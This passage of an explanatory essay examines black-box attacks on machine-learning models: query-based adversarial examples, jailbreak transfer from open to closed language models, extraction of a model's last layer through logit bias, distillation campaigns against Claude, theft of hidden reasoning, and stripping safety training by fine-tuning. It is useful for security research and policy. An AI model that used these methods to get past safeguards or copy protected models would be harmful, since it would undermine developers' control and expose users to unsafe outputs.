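These conditions were easy for the attacker, though. The images were small, simple handwritten digits, the attacker could change each pixel by 30% of the range from black to white, and any wrong digit counted as a success. Getting a particular wrong answer from a model trained on photographs is harder. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cite an earlier attack on the image-recognition company Clarifai in which only 18% of the examples designed to produce a particular wrong answer transferred.

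### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

If every network had its own arbitrary flaws, none of this would work. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the targets, and the correlation does not have to be strong. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the $n$ pixels have gradients with the same sign in both models, and $m$ is the average size of the target's gradient. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction the substitute recommends, the target's output changes by about

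$$\epsilon m n\,(2q - 1)$$

When $q = 1$, the substitute's gradient is as good as the target's own, and when $q = 0.5$, the two models are unrelated and the effects cancel out. In the toy cat classifier with 100 pixels and a score of +2, an attacker with the true gradient has to move each pixel by just over 0.02 to change the answer from cat to dog. With a substitute that gets 80 of the 100 signs right ($q = 0.8$), the useful changes outnumber the harmful ones by 60, so each pixel has to move by just over 0.033. The attack still works with the gradient hidden, but the attacker's change is more visible.

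Models that learn the same task from similar data probably rely on many of the same features, so agreement well above half is not very surprising. Biggio and Roli point out that the idea of attacking a surrogate predates the attacks on deep networks.

Making the target more robust can stop transfer. Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples computed from the network's own gradient fooled it 10.12% of the time, but those computed from a substitute's gradient fooled it 38.54% of the time, so much of the apparent robustness was gradient masking. After training with changes of 0.3, the substitute's success rate fell to 1.31%, but they tested only the one-step attack.

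### Estimating the gradient from scores

With score access, the attacker can measure the gradient directly. To find out how the target's score $f$ depends on pixel $i$, the attacker makes that pixel slightly brighter, then slightly darker, and compares the two scores:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a change to pixel $i$ alone. This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per pixel, as *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) notes. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so one gradient takes 1,568 queries. Comparing each changed image with the original instead would take only about half as many, but is less accurate.

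Estimating one gradient for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels takes 536,406 queries, two for each of its 268,203 values. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts the time for each evaluation of a large network at tens of milliseconds on one graphics processor. At 20 milliseconds per query, a single gradient would take about three hours, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a small batch of pixels, updated those, and moved on to another batch, starting with the pixels that seemed to matter most.

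Ilyas and colleagues saved far more by changing all the pixels at once. They added a small amount of random noise $u$ to the image, subtracted the same noise from another copy, and compared the scores. The difference measures how much of the gradient lies in the direction of $u$. Averaging over $k$ random directions gives an estimate of the whole gradient:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2k\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

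where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. This works because each bracket is roughly $2\sigma\,(\nabla f \cdot u_i)$, and the average of $(\nabla f \cdot u)\,u$ over all random directions is exactly $\nabla f$.

The attack estimates each gradient from only 50 queries, or 25 pairs. In a space of 268,203 dimensions, 25 random directions capture only about 1% of the gradient's length. The attack still works because the errors are random and differ from step to step, while the small correct part keeps moving the image in the same direction. It made an ImageNet classifier give the chosen wrong label for 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps. Finite differences would need roughly 50 times as many queries to estimate a single gradient.

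Many services return scores for only a few of the likeliest labels. If an attacker wants the model to label a picture of skiers "dog", and "dog" is not on the list, the attacker has no score to improve. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a photograph of a dog. They gradually blended in the skiers, adjusting the image at each stage so that "dog" stayed on the list. When the attacker could see only the top label and its score, the median number of queries rose to 49,624 and the success rate fell slightly, to 93.6%.

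The attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, which did not publish its full list of labels and gave scores that were not probabilities. The altered picture still looked like skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The limit on how much each pixel could change had to be twice as large as in the ImageNet tests.

### Finding the boundary

An attacker who sees only the model's label learns almost nothing from small changes to an ordinary image, because the label stays the same. Queries are more useful at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another. About half of all small changes there flip the label, so the attacker learns something from every query.

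*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that already gets an answer the attacker wants. Random noise often works, or a photograph of a dalmatian if the attacker wants a picture of a cat classified as a dalmatian. The attack then repeatedly takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the picture the attacker wants misclassified, and if the answer is still wrong, it takes a small step towards that picture. If either step restores the correct answer, the attack discards it and tries another. It adjusts the step sizes so that about half of the sideways steps succeed.

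Against a standard ImageNet network, the attack needed about 1.2 million queries to converge, and by then its changes to the picture were about as small as those from the best gradient attacks. An attacker who accepts larger changes can stop much earlier. In the dalmatian example, the picture clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries. Defensive distillation made little difference because the attack never uses a gradient. Two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

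A random walk wastes many queries because it doesn't use information from the steps it rejects. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both the successful and the failed steps to estimate which way the boundary faces. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers whose answers vary at random, breaks each round into three steps.

First, the attacker draws a line between the current misclassified image and the original and finds the boundary by binary search, halving the interval with each query. For a 299 by 299 colour photograph, the recommended precision takes about 27 queries. Next, the attacker adds small random changes $u_b$ to the image at the boundary and records $\phi = +1$ if the answer is still wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it is right again. The direction estimate is

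$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the changes. This is the earlier formula with the scores reduced to plus or minus one. If the boundary is nearly flat at that point, the sideways parts of the changes cancel out, and what remains points straight across it into the region of wrong answers. Finally, the attacker jumps some way in that direction, which leaves room to search back towards the original from a better angle.

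The number of random changes in each round grows with the square root of the round number. If the first round uses 100, 30 rounds use about 11,200, and the binary searches bring the total to roughly 12,000 queries.

### What withholding scores buys the defender

| Route | What the attacker sees | Queries | What the defender can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute model | Labels | 800 to 6,400 for digits, spent once | Only the number of queries |
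| Finite differences | Scores | 536,406 per gradient for a photograph | Scores |
| Random directions | All scores | 11,550 per photograph | Scores |
| Random directions | Top label and its score | 49,624 per photograph | The remaining score |
| Random directions | Top label | 2.7 million per photograph | Only the number of queries |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | About 10,000 for a passable result, 1.2 million to converge | Only the number of queries |
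| HopSkipJump | Top label | Roughly 12,000 for 30 rounds | Only the number of queries |

The attacks in the table differ in how small a change they aim for and in whether they need a particular wrong label, so only the three random-direction rows are properly comparable. For the label-only attack, Ilyas and colleagues constructed a score by adding noise to an image 50 times and counting how often the model still returned the target label. The attack succeeded on 90% of images.

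By that comparison, an attack takes about 230 times as many queries when the scores are hidden. Clarifai at the time charged $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack at its prices would have cost about $22 per picture with full scores, $113 with only the top score and nearly $6,500 with labels alone. That would have been a serious obstacle for someone trying to get a few thousand banned images past a filter. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump have since removed much of that obstacle by making better use of the same yes-or-no answers. Hiding the scores therefore protects a model less than it did, even though the developer reveals no more information.

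Unlike the other methods, building a substitute model takes a mostly fixed amount of work. The attacker can then use the model on any number of images without querying the target again until the attack itself. Limiting queries per account slows the other methods in proportion, but does little against a substitute the attacker has already built.

### From open language models to closed ones

These methods do not transfer easily to chatbots. Finite differences require tiny changes to the input, which are impossible with text. The Boundary Attack needs an input that the model already gets wrong. Such an input is trivial to find for images, but finding one is most of the difficulty of a jailbreak. However, attackers rarely have to train a substitute language model, because they can download an open-weight model and experiment on that instead.

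In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used gradients from open models to optimise a string of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. When they added the same string to requests sent to closed chatbots, these often complied too, though some were far more resistant than others. *TAO-Attack* (2026) repeats the experiment with an improved search on one small open model, Vicuna-7B. Its string worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the period of the original attack. Success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini Flash models. All four of these closed models are well behind the current frontier.

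*JailBound* (November 2026) found the same pattern when it optimised jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and tried them unchanged on many others. They worked 56.5% of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-32B and between 24% and 50% of the time on four of Meta's Llama models. The rates were lowest on Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models, and Google's Gemini models fell in between. The optimisation may partly explain why the jailbreaks often failed on other models, since the most aggressively optimised prompts seemed to exploit quirks of Qwen2.5-14B that the others did not share.

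*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that attacks that worked on weaker open models often failed on the largest one, so an attacker targeting a frontier model does better to practise on a large open model than a small one. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open models in pairs by checking whether they grouped the same ordinary prompts together internally. Attacks never transferred poorly between models with very similar groupings. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses to strong jailbreaks, so a model that differs from the one an attacker practised on may still be vulnerable.

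Jailbreaks still sometimes transfer to frontier systems. According to the notes for CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson, head of the AI security company Gray Swan AI, discussed jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems." The notes give no success rate, so they don't show how common this is.

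The closed models' advantage may not come from secrecy alone. OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models to refuse harmful requests, and may run classifiers in front of them. Any of these could lower the transfer rate, and none of the comparisons separates their effects.

### What if the attacker has everything but the weights?

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of hidden weights, although that was not its purpose. Its experiment used small models with a billion parameters. For each of 25 collections of training data, the researchers took three existing models trained from scratch on that data with different random seeds, and gave them all the same safety training. An attacker who knew a developer's complete training recipe but could not get the weights would be in much the same position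 as someone who had one of these models and wanted to attack another trained on the same data.

Researchers sent each of 3,212 public jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. With separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779. Even repeating a run with the same seed did not closely reproduce the model's weaknesses, because tiny differences in the hardware's calculations add up during training.

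A secret pretraining run hides which jailbreak template works best on the model, and the recipe does not reveal this. Chang and colleagues tested 91 templates and found that the most effective one on one model was also the most effective on another run in only 27% of pairs. But this figure overstates the attacker's difficulty, because the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a separate run with the same data. An attacker who can query the target also doesn't need to know the best template in advance, since trying all 91 takes very little time.

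The prompts came from public collections, so they were not tuned to any one of these models. Attacks optimized using a particular model's gradients might transfer worse, as the *JailBound* results suggest. A billion-parameter model is also far smaller than frontier models.

In the experiment, the pattern of refusals on 50 random prompts was also enough to identify a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time. This took 1,000 queries, at 20 replies per prompt. If a company builds a product on an open model without saying which one, an attacker may therefore be able to identify the model and download a very close relative of the target. However, the researchers showed this only for models with the same safety training, and a company's own training might blur the pattern.

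### A secret with a proof

Most of these defences rely on the attacker's copy differing from the target model in some unspecified way. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, tried to make that difference something like a cryptographic key.

Their image classifier consists of $M$ smaller yes-or-no classifiers. For each one, the defender randomly divides the categories into two groups, say cats, ships and frogs against everything else, and trains it to tell the groups apart. Each category thus has its own string of $M$ pluses and minuses, which the defender keeps secret. To classify an image, the system runs all the small classifiers and picks the category whose string is closest to their outputs. If every string differs from the outputs in more than $Mr$ places, where $r$ is a small fraction that the defender chooses, the system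 gives no answer.

The attacker may know the training data, the training method and the whole design, but not the random groups. The strings for two categories differ in about half their positions, so to get a cat labeled as a dog, the attacker has to change the outputs of many small classifiers without knowing which groups any of them distinguishes.

The guarantee depends on an assumption about a single small classifier. Take one that puts cats and dogs in different groups, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the attacker's change fails to flip it. Shi and colleagues assume that $\delta$ cannot be too close to zero, whatever change the attacker picks within the permitted limit. If so, and if $r$ is less than $\delta/2$, the attacker's chance of fooling the whole system is below

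$$\exp\!\left(-2M\left(\frac{\delta}{2} - r\right)^2\right)$$

With 500 small classifiers, $\delta = 0.3$ and $r = 0.05$, this is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.1 raises it to 1, which is no guarantee.

The argument therefore depends on $\delta$ being large enough, which nobody has proved. Shi and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 by training 40 random classifiers and attacking them with adversarial examples from an ordinary network. The assumption held for most pairs of categories. But it failed for many images when the attacker was aiming for "frog", apparently because the networks learned to recognise frogs separately whichever group frogs were in.

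The proof also applies only if the attacker chooses all the queries before seeing any answers, which covers one round of training a substitute model. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the system also held up well against ten rounds, counting a refusal to answer as a success for the defender. But the paper excludes attacks that choose each query based on the previous answer, such as the Boundary Attack. By its estimate, these attacks need at least 10,000 queries, but a patient outsider would turn to them next.

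The random grouping is a much better secret than a hidden design because the defender can replace it after a leak and the proof quantifies the risk from the attackers it covers. Replacing it requires retraining all the small classifiers. The method does not combine well with adversarial training, because robust classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary images, so the defender has to raise $r$. It also needs a fixed list of categories, which a chatbot does not have.

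## Does withholding logits stop a closed model from being copied?

Copying a closed model can mean recovering its parameters, the numbers that training produced, or building a different model that behaves similarly. Researchers call both model extraction. Withholding logits makes parameters harder to recover, although another feature of the interface turned out to matter more. A company that only wants the behaviour is hardly hindered by missing logits, because it can train its own model on the closed model's written answers.

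### Solving for the parameters

The simplest extraction takes only school algebra. A bank might decide on loans with a logistic regression, a small model that multiplies each fact about an applicant by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $\beta$, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)}}$$

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, pointed out that anyone who sees the probability can undo the last step:

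$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

Each reply then gives a linear equation in the unknown weights, so a model with $d$ inputs takes only $d + 1$ queries.

If the bank's model has two inputs, an attacker can recover the whole model with three queries. Suppose it returns 0.269 when both inputs are 0. That makes the left-hand side −1, so the constant is −1. Setting only the first input to 1 returns 0.731, which makes the left-hand side +1, so the first weight is 2. Setting only the second input to 1 returns 0.182, which makes the left-hand side about −1.5, so the second weight is −0.5.

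On public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of 41 queries per logistic regression and never more than 113, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. The cost doesn't depend on how much data the owner trained the model on. They also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and after 11,125 queries their copy agreed with it on 99.96% of test inputs. On Amazon's machine learning service, they extracted a model for reading handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. (They had trained the target themselves, in their own account.)

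If the bank's model answered only yes or no, the three queries would return "no", "yes" and "no", which reveals very little. But the attacker could raise the first input gradually and find that the answer changes at 0.5. Enough of these points determine the boundary between yes and no. They don't determine the size of the weights, because doubling all the weights and the constant doesn't move the boundary, but a copy can give the same answers without the right size. For several kinds of model, Tramèr and colleagues' label-only attacks still matched the target on more than 99% of inputs, though they took up to 100 times as many queries.

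An extracted copy can reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to build a close approximation of a face-recognition model with 412,160 parameters. They then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in the original model's training data. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 20 times as many queries.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these methods do not scale up to commercial language models. Commercial models are vastly larger, their inputs are tokens that an attacker can't change by tiny amounts, and they contain components that the existing attacks can't handle. But their last layer has a very simple structure, and the researchers extracted it from two OpenAI models for less than $20 in total.

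### Counting the columns

Before a language model computes its logits, it reduces the whole text so far to a list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of this list is the model's width. The last layer multiplies the hidden vector $h$ by a fixed matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's open model LLaMA 7B has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so every set of 32,000 logits depends on only 4,096 numbers.

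A toy model with five tokens and a width of two shows why this matters. Say its last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The attacker knows none of this and sees only the logits:

| Token | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
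| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |

The third column is the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would again give some combination of the first two columns, and so would a thousandth. The number of columns that are not combinations of the others is called the rank, and here it never rises above two, so the attacker has learned the model's width. In general, if the attacker stacks $n$ replies side by side in a matrix $Q$, and $H$ contains the corresponding hidden vectors, then

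$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le d$$

where $d$ is the width. With enough varied prompts, the rank almost always reaches $d$ and stops there.

Real logits contain rounding errors, so the later columns never exactly match a combination of the earlier ones. The attacker instead computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and estimates the width from the point where they suddenly become tiny. For five of six open models, this estimate was within 1 of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

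The columns also reveal most of the last layer itself. In the toy example, the first two columns are $W$ multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix. The attacker cannot remove this matrix by looking at logits, because for any invertible matrix $A$

$$W h = (W A)(A^{-1} h)$$

and a model with the last layer $WA$ and suitably altered hidden vectors would give exactly the same replies. Carlini and colleagues prove that logits cannot settle which version is the real one in a standard transformer, the design that nearly all language models use. If the developer stores the weights at very low precision, that might in principle give the answer away, but the calculation could be extremely hard.

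### Getting five scores to reveal all the others

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial service that returned complete logits. At the start of 2024, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens. It also had a feature called logit bias, which let customers raise or lower the logits of tokens they chose, for example to stop a model from using certain words.

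Together, these two features exposed everything. If a customer adds a large bias $B$ to an unlikely token, it moves up into the visible five. Let $y_i$ be its reported log-probability and $y_R$ that of the token that was likeliest to begin with. Then

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

The attacker needs only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each query compares four tokens with the most likely one, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 25,000 queries.

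Hiding the log-probabilities did not prevent the attack as long as customers could still set biases, because the amount of bias a token needs before the model outputs it also reveals its logit. The most precise version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were visible.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models:

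| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted their data afterwards.

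Carlini and colleagues extracted only the last layer, which is much less than a working model. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, that layer has about 131 million of some 7 billion parameters, or less than 2%. They saw no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it, which are not linear, and no immediate practical use for the last layer alone. But they worried that anyone could extract even some precise parameters from a commercial language model, and that later attacks might extract more.

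OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them about the attack and suggested several fixes. Refusing to return log-probabilities for requests that use logit bias makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens stops the attack. A developer can also pad the last layer with extra dimensions of random noise. The researchers did this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

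### Guessing the width of GPT-3.5

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness at about the same time. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped somewhere between 4,600 and 4,650, but the team guessed that the true width was 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two and that corrupted replies would push the measurement up, so 504 corrupted replies could turn 4,096 into 4,600. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not always choose powers of two, as with babbage-002. Other models with a width of 4,096 tend to have about 7 billion parameters, so the team thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about as many for each token, though its total could be much higher.

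They also found a way to make later attacks with fewer queries. In the toy model, an attacker who has the first two columns can work out all the logits of a new reply from the first two. If these are 4 and 1, the others must be 5, 7 and −1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,096, this cuts the number of queries for each new reply by a factor of about 24. Collecting the columns takes many queries, but one person can do it and publish them for everyone else.

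Finlayson and colleagues considered it insufficient to remove log-probabilities alone. Doing so would raise the estimated cost of extracting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's last layer from $2,000 to perhaps $20,000, which would stop a student but not a rival company. Removing logit bias, the setting that lets customers adjust the model's scores, is a much stronger defence. Nobody at the time knew how to reconstruct the full scores without it. The defence may not be permanent, since Carlini and colleagues suspected that other settings, such as an adjustable temperature, could also leak logits.

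Finlayson and colleagues would have preferred providers not to close the leak. The set of outputs a model can give works like a fingerprint, so customers could use it to check which model they are paying for, or to catch a company reselling someone else's open model as its own. They could also spot unannounced updates. If the logits change but still fit the old fingerprint, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

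Scores can also leak information unrelated to the model's parameters. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the scores available through a standard API carried information about attributes the question had not asked about. A simple classifier could identify these attributes better than chance, even with only the top 20 scores and as few as 100 training examples.

Withholding logits is probably only a minor obstacle to someone searching for a jailbreak. Access to scores made attacks on image classifiers far easier, but a person attacking a chatbot can read its refusals and practise on open models, whose logits are all visible.

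### Copying a model from its answers

A company that distils a language model trains its own model, the student, to predict the original's answers token by token. The student would learn more from each token if it also saw the original's full probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the text shows only that the original model produced "Canberra", while the probabilities might show that it also gave "Sydney" a small chance. A student that learns from text alone probably needs more examples, but an attacker can collect them by sending the original model more prompts.

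In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. The companies concentrated on coding, the use of software tools and long tasks that Claude carries out on its own. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

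In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a letter to two US senators. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a Reuters report that put it at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accused seven companies and gave higher figures for several of them:

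| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | | No count |

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so they can't be added together. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, so a company can distil a model without querying it.

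Limits on each account would have done little about this. The exchanges reported in the June letter average about 26 per account per day, which a programmer could easily exceed in ordinary work. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. This account-level monitoring doesn't depend on hiding anything about the model.

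### How strong is the evidence?

The counts and most of the attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic has described the kinds of evidence it used, including IP addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but outsiders can't verify much of it. Google and OpenAI also reported coordinated campaigns by Chinese companies in February, according to Lawfare.

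In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) backed the accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of the advisory's details look wrong. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, well after R1 came out.

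TechInformed reported that none of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly, and Alibaba did not immediately comment on the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar argument after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3, released in July. According to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

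Campaigns of roughly this kind very probably took place, since several American companies and agencies reported them. Their effect on any Chinese model is much harder to determine. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but does not say how large the gains were. All of the Chinese companies also do their own research, so a good model trained partly on Claude's answers might have been nearly as good without them.

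A developer has no more control over a copied model than over stolen weights, which matters for safety. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. US export controls do not help much. Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export administration, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model."

Safeguards and restricted access, neither of which involves logits, did seem to hinder these companies. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards interfered too much. Its staff switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, however, Alibaba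 quickly moved its traffic to another.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are especially useful for training a student model because they show how the original model reached its answer, and they can also contain private or dangerous information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore show customers only a summary of the steps or leave them out entirely.

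Hiding the reasoning has not worked well. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from models of all three companies with ordinary customer access. They had no originals to compare it with, but its length closely tracked the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. In some cases, the hidden reasoning contained hazardous information that the model had refused to give in its visible answer.

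Customers were at risk too. Developers often publish records of their work with AI models, and these can include encrypted reasoning that the developers can't read. Panfilov and colleagues recovered 182 passwords, access keys and other credentials from such records. The encryption had made this worse because developers couldn't check the reasoning before sharing it.

Anthropic's September report describes companies doing the same thing for distillation. One sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Hidden reasoning is different for every answer, so stealing one piece does not reveal the next, but an extraction method keeps working until the developer notices and blocks it.

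Anthropic has since made such methods harder to use and has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before it responds, so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training. But even hiding the reasoning completely would not stop distillation. In the February campaigns, DeepSeek had Claude write new step-by-step explanations of finished answers. A student model can learn from these explanations even if they don't match how Claude reached the answers.

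### Spoiling the answers

If a developer can't hide what a copier needs, it can try to make the copy worse. To hinder parameter recovery, it can add random noise to the logits. The noise blurs the sudden drop in the singular values, but it also makes the logits less accurate for honest customers. If the developer draws fresh noise for every reply, an attacker can average it out by repeating queries, though it takes 100 repetitions of each query to reduce the noise to a tenth.

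Adding noise to the scores does not hinder a student model that learns from text, so the developer has to change the text. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the copier pays for less valuable data. Slightly worsening the answers also avoids alerting the copier, as closing its account would. But the same advisory describes Chinese companies using elaborate quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

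The harm to honest users depends on how often the developer wrongly suspects them. If a service handles 100 million honest exchanges a day and wrongly suspects one in a thousand, it will give 100,000 spoiled answers a day. A user who gets subtly wrong code may use it, whereas an error message would let them complain or go elsewhere.

Altering answers to suspected distillers may affect innocent users, even when the developer's suspicion is right. Resellers mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If Anthropic had altered those answers, it would have spoiled some of Moonshot's training data, but Moonshot's customers would have received the altered answers first.

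## What do closed weights protect, and for how long?

Closed weights hide gradients and other information that would make attacks easier, but more importantly, they let the developer keep control of every run. An attacker with a working jailbreak still has to send each request to the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse it. Someone who has the weights can run the model on rented hardware without the developer's permission.

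### What control allows

A developer that runs its own model can screen requests, replace a classifier overnight, ban a customer or refuse to let customers retrain it. If something goes badly wrong, it can switch the model off. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will "hold it back when something looks wrong." Once a model is in use, they can do this only if nobody else has a copy.

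A developer would keep most of these powers even if it published its system prompt, its classifiers and its whole training recipe. It would still decide which requests to run. As the experiment with identically trained models showed, the full recipe does not reproduce the same weights.

A developer has less control if it sells fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Developers now screen the examples that customers upload. But in 2025, Brendan Murphy and colleagues still used the fine-tuning services for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models to produce models that complied with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks. The developer can at least monitor requests to a fine-tuned model and close the service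 if necessary.

### What is lost on release

Removing the safeguards from a model with published weights is cheap. A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining on trillions of tokens of text. It learns to refuse from a much smaller amount of training afterwards, which mostly changes when the model uses its knowledge and leaves the knowledge itself in place. A little more training can therefore undo the refusals without making the model noticeably less capable.

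In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 8B in one minute and from Llama 3 70B in 30 minutes, using a single graphics processor. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the 70B run would cost $1.50. Only one person has to do this, because they can upload the altered model for others to use. Classifiers are even easier to bypass, because anyone who downloads a model can choose not to run them.

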